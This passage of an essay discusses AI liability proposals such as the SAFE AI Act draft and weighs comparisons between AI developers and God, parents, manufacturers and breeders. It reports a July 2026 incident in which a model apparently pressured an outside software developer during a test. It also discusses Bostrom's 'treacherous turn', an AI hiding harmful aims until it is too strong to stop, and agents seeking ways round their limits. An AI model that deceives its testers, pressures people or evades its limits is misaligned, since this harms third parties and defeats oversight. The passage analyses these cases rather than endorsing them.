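Members of the US Congress have proposed new grounds for suing developers, which AB 316 does not provide. The most ambitious proposal is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. They published an outline on November 19, 2026, with a press release from Jacobs' office titled *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*. Targeted News Service carried their announcement of a full discussion draft on December 2.

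According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A developer who said "we never meant it to do that" would be describing the kind of action the clause covers, so the excuse would come close to supporting liability. The clause also concerns third parties, whom the release argument leaves out.

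If a victim would have to prove carelessness, the clause might add little to the existing law of negligence. Otherwise, it would be a form of strict liability, under which someone who causes harm has to pay however careful they were.

The draft is not law, and in early December 2026 it had only one Republican backer. If Congress passed it, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and it would not override stronger state laws.

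Other members of Congress have narrower plans. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

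### Who was at fault, and who can prove it

Some members of the Trump administration prefer to rely on existing liability law. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued it would work better than new rules. But Eastland also found that there are few precedents on who pays for the damage a rogue agent does or how careful a company has to be.

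The July 2026 incident shows how hard it could be to divide the blame. Anthropic made Mythos 5, AISI set the task, and the software developer the model pressured had no connection to either. Each organisation could point to something the other did. Barring the argument that the model acted on its own narrows the dispute to the two organisations, but it doesn't determine each one's share of the liability.

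The victim may also be unable to prove that anyone was careless. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, published a model state law in July that would make developers of frontier AI strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or a lack of human control. The institute argues that the evidence victims would otherwise need is "locked inside" a few companies' laboratories. It also compares frontier AI to blasting and storing explosives, for which courts have long imposed strict liability.

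Critics reply that strict liability would discourage innovation. LawAI, a legal research group, considers this the strongest objection and answers that the rule only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. This answer is reasonable, but it assumes that developers receive enough of the benefit to cover the cost. Suppose that a model is worth $10 billion to the public and does $1 billion of harm, but earns its developer only $500 million. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $500 million by releasing the model, so it would not release it, and the public would miss a net gain of $9 billion. A legislature might then use taxes to pay part of the compensation.

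### Harm too large to compensate

For a catastrophe, strict liability has the opposite fault and makes developers too careless. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so one that cared only about its own money might leave out a safeguard whose benefit to everyone else was well worth the cost, even if it knew a court would hold it liable for all the harm.

Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer that might have to pay for the whole disaster would charge more for a model without the safeguard. But few insurers could pay for the worst disasters. A defendant can run out of money after much smaller harms too, as Character.AI's bankruptcy suggests.

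The SAFE AI Act draft deals with this partly by having government evaluators test models before companies use or release them, and by letting the Commerce Secretary block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous. Blocking a release would do more for someone who would otherwise be killed than a lawsuit by their family.

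## When the comparison helps and when it lends unearned trust

Courts and legislators can decide who pays for the harm an AI agent causes without asking whether its developer resembles God. Some people use the creator analogy to excuse releasing an agent, but some philosophers use it to argue that makers owe more than they admit, and others borrow arguments from the philosophy of religion to test claims about AI.

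### Duties to the minds we make

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, discuss AI systems with humanlike reasoning and capacity for joy and suffering. Someone might think people owe such a system less than they owe a human stranger, because it exists only thanks to them. Suppose a robot of this kind costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. After two years, its owner would rather spend the $10 on a magazine subscription. When the robot objects, the owner says it should be grateful for the time it has had.

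A rancher might defend killing a steer in the same way. The steer has had a good life on the hills and would never have existed if the rancher had not planned to sell the meat. Schwitzgebel and Garza are unsure whether this defence works for the steer, but they reject it for the robot. They compare the owner to a couple who painlessly kill their son on his ninth birthday because they would rather buy a boat. The couple could truthfully say that he had eight happy years and that they wouldn't have had him if they had expected to pay until he was eighteen, but nobody would accept this as a defence.

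Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that makers would have extra duties to such systems, "similar to those of parent to child or god to creature". The comparison with God captures a kind of control that the comparison with parents doesn't. Parents can't choose how cheerful their daughter will normally be, but a developer might be able to set an AI's usual level of happiness. A maker with more control over its creature is responsible for more of the creature's suffering.

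This use of the analogy gives developers more obligations, so they gain nothing from it unless they meet them. It also works if God has no duties, as some theologians hold, because the reasoning depends on control, which human makers would have. But it covers only what developers owe to AI systems that can suffer or enjoy life. Showing what they owe to other people, such as a stranger whose computer an agent has damaged, requires a different argument.

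### A cost of suspecting hidden aims

The philosopher John Danaher compares AI itself with God in a summary of one of his papers published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He is responding to Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2014 that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. Critics had suggested keeping such an AI in a sealed environment and releasing it only after it had behaved well in many tests. Bostrom replied that an AI with harmful aims would have a reason to behave well until it was too strong to stop. He called the later switch to harmful behavior a "treacherous turn".

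Danaher thinks that this reply resembles sceptical theism, which says that an evil may have a purpose even if humans can't see one. In both cases, someone points to a mind far greater than ours and concludes that we can't infer how things are from how they seem. Critics object that if God may have unknown reasons for anything, God may have unknown reasons for deceiving people in scripture. By the same reasoning, someone who finds a bleeding child tied to a tree couldn't be sure that it was right to help.

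Danaher argues that Bostrom's reasoning has a similar consequence, because if good behaviour is never evidence of good aims, no test can reassure anyone. He originally suggested that IBM's Watson, a question-answering system, might already be hiding its abilities. The AI researcher Kaj Sotala objected that people know enough about how such systems work to rule this out, and Danaher conceded that he had gone too far. But he still thinks we would struggle to recognise when an AI began to deceive us. He concludes that either the suspicion is so sweeping that Bostrom's argument must be flawed, or the argument is sound and people should consider shutting down every AI project of this kind.

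Tests can be better or worse at catching a model with hidden aims. Suppose the odds are 9 to 1 that a model has none, and that a model without hidden aims passes a certain test 99% of the time. If a model with hidden aims would pass 95% of the time, a pass raises the odds only to about 9.4 to 1. A better test that caught half of such models, while still passing 99% of the others, would raise the odds to nearly 18 to 1 after a pass. Nobody can run a better test on God, but developers can make a model's good behaviour stronger evidence by improving their tests, for instance by measuring how much its conduct changes when it thinks nobody is checking.

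Danaher's comparison is useful even though the two cases differ in this way. It identifies a drawback that Bostrom's supporters might have overlooked, and the difference suggests how to reduce it. Neither point is a reason to trust the developer.

### What the charge of playing God can mean

People who accuse scientists of "playing God" also compare makers with God, but to stress how unlike God the makers are. Philosophers often dismiss the charge. *‘Playing God’ and ‘Vexing Nature’* (Kirkham, 2006) reports that the bioethicist John Harris called it a "non-starter".

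The charge is weak if it means only that scientists are interfering with nature. Humans are part of nature, so on one view a power station is as natural as a bird's nest. Few people now worry about grafted fruit trees, which suggests that "unnatural" often just means unfamiliar. The charge is no stronger if it means that scientists are breaking God's rules, unless the accuser can explain how he knows them. Kirkham cites Plato's point that people who claim to know the divine will are putting themselves in God's role.

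In *Playing God* (2016), the philosopher John Weckert gives the phrase a better meaning. He argues that technology is rapidly extending human control into unfamiliar situations where people lack the competence to decide well. His example is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the Earth's climate. A government might be able to cool the planet long before anyone knew how to choose the right temperature or what the cooling would do to rainfall in India. Similarly, a developer can build an agent before anyone knows how to decide what it should be free to do.

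Kirkham thinks the charge often expresses doubt about the character and intentions of the people involved. She cites a British survey about new food technologies, in which 70% of respondents called genetic engineering morally wrong but only 27% called it frightening. So at least 43% thought it wrong without finding it frightening, which means fear can't be the whole explanation. The survey doesn't show that their moral judgment was correct.

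Mizrahi's *How to Play the “Playing God” Card* turns the charge into three questions about a new technology. Could it get out of human control? Could it have consequences that nobody foresaw? Could people misuse it? The questions correspond to God's power, knowledge and goodness, and each "yes" strengthens the case against using the technology until people understand the dangers better. Mizrahi applies the questions to weapons that choose their own targets. The answers also show what kind of remedy to look for. If the only "yes" is about misuse, for example, new laws may help more than better engineering.

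The word "could" makes these questions too easy to answer. Penicillin would have failed all three, since doctors could not control how patients took it, few people foresaw how widely bacteria would become resistant, and farmers fed antibiotics to healthy animals. It was still right to use penicillin, so we also have to ask how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, and who would suffer from a delay.

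Weckert calls the phrase "playing God" redundant from a secular point of view, because the objection then rests entirely on consequences. Mizrahi replies that his version depends on the concept of a perfect being and not on any claim about causes. This reply is unconvincing, because nobody can say whether a weapon might get out of control without some idea of what it might cause. The concept of God can still be useful as a checklist, since it may prompt an engineer who has thought only about accidents to think about misuse as well.

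The checklist also leaves out authority. Even a farmer who understands his pesticide perfectly, can control it precisely and would never misuse it needs his neighbour's permission to spray her field. Likewise, a developer that answered "no" to all three of Mizrahi's questions would still have to explain what gave it the right to decide for the people at risk.

### Treating AI as divine

Many religious critics worry less about AI developers acting like gods than about people treating AI as a god. Christianity Today's *The Silicon Calf* (2025) takes its title from the golden calf in Exodus. While Moses was on Mount Sinai hearing from God, the Israelites grew impatient and made the calf because they wanted an idol they could see and control. In *Religion And Rogue AI* (religionprof, 2026), the biblical scholar James McGrath says his big concern is that people will treat "the work of their hands"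 as divine, not that AI will become sentient and rebel.

A few people have done so openly. The self-driving car engineer Anthony Levandowski founded an AI church called Way of the Future. According to The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, he closed it in February 2021 and gave its last $172,000 or so to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation. In November 2023 he announced that he was restarting it and that, by his own count, a "couple thousand people" were joining him, which is still a tiny congregation.

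*Antiqua et nova*, a note the Vatican published in January 2025, warns that people who make AI a substitute for God end up worshipping humanity. Reverence for an AI product can easily spread to the company that developed it. Customers who believe that a model knows everything may also assume that the people who trained it are competent.

The Indian theologian Vinay Samuel makes both kinds of comparison. Christian Daily International's *AI cannot become conscious, Indian theologian Vinay Samuel argues* reports a paper he gave in October 2026, in which he warned that AI had revived an ancient urge "to play God". He also linked reports of AI systems acting outside their designers' rules to human disobedience in the Bible. The first comparison criticises the designers, but they might find the second comforting, because in the traditional reading of Genesis, Adam and Eve are to blame for eating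 the fruit and God's design was good. But when an AI agent breaks a rule, the fault may well lie in its training.

Bylieva and Nordmann argue that the words people use for a technology affect how they perceive it and how it functions. They see the willingness to treat AI as all-knowing and let it choose the best course as a wish to be relieved of responsibility. They point out that most of the unethical things AI does today can be traced to human decisions, such as choosing biased training data. Their extreme example is Norman, an AI whose makers trained it on images and captions about death and then called it psychopathic.

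They suggest thinking of AI as an alien intelligence instead, with abilities far beyond ours but not all-knowing. This would probably be an improvement, although the associations of "alien" might make people more afraid than the evidence justifies. Bylieva and Nordmann support their claim about words with philosophy and examples. Psychologists have tried to measure whether words have this kind of effect.

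### Whether a metaphor changes people's judgment

The best-known experiments are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in Addison, an invented city. Half the students read a version that described crime as a wild beast preying on the city, and half read one that described it as a virus infecting the city, with identical crime figures. The students then said what Addison should do, and the researchers sorted the answers into enforcement, such as more police and prisons, and social reform, such as better schools.

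Among students who had read about a beast, 74% favored enforcement, compared with 56% of the other students. Only 3% of the students named the metaphor as an influence on their answer, and most pointed to the statistics. Four online experiments followed, with 172 to 253 people in each analysis. In the last two, participants chose which part of the problem to investigate further. The table shows the share who chose the police or the prisons.

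| How people met the words | Beast | Virus |
|---|---|---|
| Several metaphorical phrases in the report | 74% | 56% |
| One word in the first sentence | 71% | 54% |
| A synonym task before a report without the metaphor | 64% | 65% |
| One word in the first sentence, then a choice of what to investigate | 40% | 22% |
| One word in the last sentence, then a choice of what to investigate | 31% | 36% |

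The word made no difference when people saw it outside the report or at the end of it. Thibodeau and Boroditsky infer that a metaphor works by giving people a framework for the facts that follow. If this is right, a chief executive who wanted the public to see a company as godlike would do best to make the comparison at the start of a speech, before mentioning any accidents.

Later results are mixed. In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Gerard Steen and colleagues (2014) ran four follow-up experiments that added a version of the text without the metaphor. They found no difference between the effects of the beast and virus metaphors. Reading about crime made people more favourable to enforcement whatever the wording. In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) found that general opinion about crime had shifted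 since their first studies, but that the metaphors still had an influence. So a metaphor can probably sway some judgments under some conditions, but we can't assume that a comparison with God would move opinion by 18 points.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like" and collected almost 12,000 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024. Only 141 people, about 1%, compared AI to a god, although the comparison became more common over the period. The god metaphor was among those that best predicted people's trust in AI and willingness to use it. A statistical model that included the metaphors and the impressions behind them explained 21% of the variation in trust, compared with 12% for one based only on the date, people's demographics and their use of AI.

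These figures don't show that calling AI a god makes people trust it, because people who already trust AI may choose grander comparisons. Not everyone meant the word as praise. One participant described a deity with enough data to make logical decisions but without the empathy and morality that keep most decisions fair.

Experiments on human-like wording have found smaller effects. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), participants compared human-like and plainer descriptions of AI systems. When the human-like version described the system as thinking or knowing, 56.5% of 642 answers favoured that version on personal trust. Describing the system as acting on its own had no significant effect, and neither did biological metaphors. Human-like wording may therefore affect trust slightly, depending on which human quality it suggests.

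### Whether thoughts of God make people trust AI

Karataş and Cutright (2023), in *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, ran eight experiments with 2,462 people in all, recording their plans before collecting the data. They reported that people were more willing to consider an AI's recommendations on food, entertainment, investment funds and dental procedures when thinking about God. They proposed that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that humans make mistakes, so they rely less on human advisers. Data on the use of automated financial advisers by 53,563 people from 21 countries showed a similar pattern.

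Cutright suggested that businesses could use subtle reminders of human smallness to make customers more open to AI recommendations. If this worked, the added trust would clearly be unearned, because a reminder of God gives a customer no information about whether the software picks good investments.

Thinking about God may not make people more accepting of AI. In *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) repeated the original paper's five online experiments, following its procedures closely. According to the original paper's entry in FORRT's public atlas of replications, none of the five effects differed statistically from zero. The first four correlations were 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00. A correlation of 0.03 would account for less than 0.1% of the differences between people.

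Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments, and they could not say why the results differed. Karataş and Cutright (2024), in *Reply to Moore et al*, suggested that the difference might come from whether participants had followed the instructions in the God exercise or from what they had thought of AI beforehand. Either could matter, but the original researchers now need to show that the effect appears reliably under conditions they specify in advance. Nine studies had suggested that reminders of God encourage people to take risks, but *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* reports two preregistered replications, with 1,104 participants, that did not reproduce that effect either.

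Being religious is different from being briefly reminded of God. In *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, Zheng and Law (2026) studied 695 Americans and found that religious people were receptive to AI's involvement in moral questions, contrary to the common assumption that they would resist it. The finding concerns believers' attitudes to chatbots, and they might think quite differently about the companies that sell them.

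Neither the crime experiments nor the God experiments tested trust in AI developers. Someone could test it directly by giving people the same account of a company's safety record and release plan, changing only the opening sentence, which would compare the company to God, a parent or a manufacturer. Participants would say whether the company should be free to decide on the release alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between 74% and 56%, the researchers would need roughly 110 people per version, or about 440 per version for a gap half that size. Until someone runs a study like this, the worry that the creator analogy makes people trust developers is reasonable but has no direct evidence behind it.

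### Makers with limits

A defender of the analogy could compare developers with a more limited maker instead of a perfect God. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine someone who runs a simulated world of conscious AIs, much like the computer game *The Sims*. This manager could cause disasters, raise the dead, or go back to a saved point and change the past, and so would be a god to the inhabitants. The philosopher David Chalmers similarly considers in *Reality+* (2022) whether our own universe might be a simulation. Whoever ran it might know everything about our world and be able to do anything in it, without being especially good or deserving worship.

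A simulator resembles a developer much more than the God of classical theism does. Its equipment might break, and it might have a deadline, a rival or a boss. But, as with Wiener's limited God, the resemblance removes the reason for trusting it. Suppose we learned that a graduate student in another universe was running ours and had let a plague continue because stopping it would have spoiled her data. Most people would ask who had approved the experiment rather than conclude that she must have had a morally sufficient reason.

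Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude from their example that the manager would probably have a duty to make sure the AIs didn't suffer needlessly. The comparison with a limited maker is therefore useful for identifying a developer's duties, but not for showing that the developer's conduct is permissible. We would have to examine the manager's conduct before approving of it, and we can examine a developer's conduct without imagining a simulator.

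The simulator is also still too powerful to be a good model for a developer releasing an agent. If a disaster kills one of the inhabitants, the simulator can load an earlier version of the world and bring her back. A developer has this power only inside its own test environments, where it can wipe a practice network and restart it. After release, it can restore an earlier version of the agent but can't revive someone the agent has killed. Philo's infant deity, who made the world badly and had no such power, is a closer comparison and an even less reassuring one.

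### Parents, manufacturers and breeders

In the survey by Cheng and colleagues, people compared AI to a tool (10%), a child (4%) or an animal (2%) far more often than to a god. Each of these three comparisons suggests a human role for the developer and is partly right.

Parents shape their children without choosing their actions, and having children gives them duties. Schwitzgebel and Garza think this model fits best when an AI could not survive without its maker's support and the maker shapes it as it grows, but that an AI with mature judgment from the start would be unlike a child. The comparison can also excuse too much. Parents are not usually liable for what their adult children do, so a company might be tempted to avoid liability by declaring its agent mature. Parents also raise one person at a time, whereas a developer can run 10,000 copies of an agent, all with the same fault.

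Manufacturers choose a design, sell it for profit and have duties to people they will never meet. They can test the product, warn about its dangers and recall it. The same is true of a developer that runs its agent as a hosted service, though a developer that has published the weights cannot recall them. The comparison is less accurate about the product because an agent, unlike a kettle with a safety switch, may look for a way round its limits. If some AI systems turned out to have interests, thinking of them as products would also hide the duties their developers had to them.

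Animal breeders are the most like developers in how they work. A breeder who wants gentle dogs keeps breeding the gentlest ones without knowing which genes make them gentle. Developers likewise reward the behaviour they want without being able to read the weights that produce it. The results can disappoint both, and one of the survey's participants compared AI to a tame wolf, which "is really cool but has potential to be dangerous". But breeders have centuries of experience with dogs, and a dog can hurt only the people near it.

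The comparisons also lead to different expectations when something goes wrong. Suppose an agent deletes a stranger's family photographs while tidying a shared online folder.

| The developer as | What people would expect it to do | What they might overlook |
|---|---|---|
| A parent | Apologise, make amends and teach the agent to behave better | The other copies with the same fault |
| A manufacturer | Pay for the loss and fix or withdraw the product | The agent's ability to find new ways to do harm |
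| A breeder | Pay for the loss and stop breeding from that line | The agent's reach, which is much greater than an animal's |
| God | Have a good reason for allowing the loss | Whether the developer has one |

In the case of the photographs, the manufacturer is the most useful comparison, because the stranger needs compensation and other people need protection from the same fault. The comparison with God doesn't suggest anything the stranger could ask for. The comparison with a parent is more useful for deciding how to treat an AI that might suffer, and the comparison with a breeder is more useful for judging how well developers understand their own systems. People can use all three without contradiction if they say which question each one is meant to answer.

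### Restating the conclusion without God

A reader can test a comparison between God and a developer by taking God out of it. This means stating the conclusion plainly, including who may do what and who might be hurt, and replacing God with whichever of God's features was supposed to matter, such as knowledge of the harm or the power to repair it. The reader can then look for evidence that the developer has that feature. If the conclusion still has support, it no longer needs the comparison, though the comparison may have helped someone think of it. If it has lost its support, people were giving the developer trust that only God had earned.

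Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that people who can decide how much a conscious being suffers should not make it suffer needlessly, which is easy to defend without reference to God. Danaher's point also holds without God, since a good test result is weak evidence whenever a system with hidden aims would have got the same result. Mizrahi's three questions still make sense without God, although answering them requires estimates of how likely and how serious the harm would be.

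Suppose a chief executive announces a new agent by saying, "God gave us freedom knowing that we would sometimes misuse it, and we are giving our agents the same gift." This means the company plans to release agents that will sometimes harm people who never agreed to the risk. It believes it knows roughly how much harm to expect, that it can limit and repair the harm, that it has the right to decide for the people in danger, and that the agents' freedom is worth the harm. The company would need evidence or an argument for each of these claims, and the announcement contains none.

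A second executive might say, "Not even God made creatures who never do wrong. So our agent can't move money without a person's approval, an outside laboratory has tested it, and we have set aside $200 million for anyone it injures." The argument would be just as strong without the first sentence. The safeguards may still be inadequate, since the laboratory may have missed something and $200 million may be too little, but people can check them.

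An argument can pass the test and still be unsound. "This agent will save 10,000 lives a year" does not mention God, but it may be false. The test also applies only to conclusions about what developers may do or how far people should trust them. A Christian who says that worshipping an AI is idolatry is making a claim about God, so it is no objection that the claim depends on God. But the related advice, that people should not hand their decisions to a system merely because it seems to know everything, needs no religious premise.

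The same test works on the other comparisons. A company that says its agent has grown up and no longer needs close supervision should be able to say, without parental language, what the agent now does reliably that it did not do before, and how the company found out.
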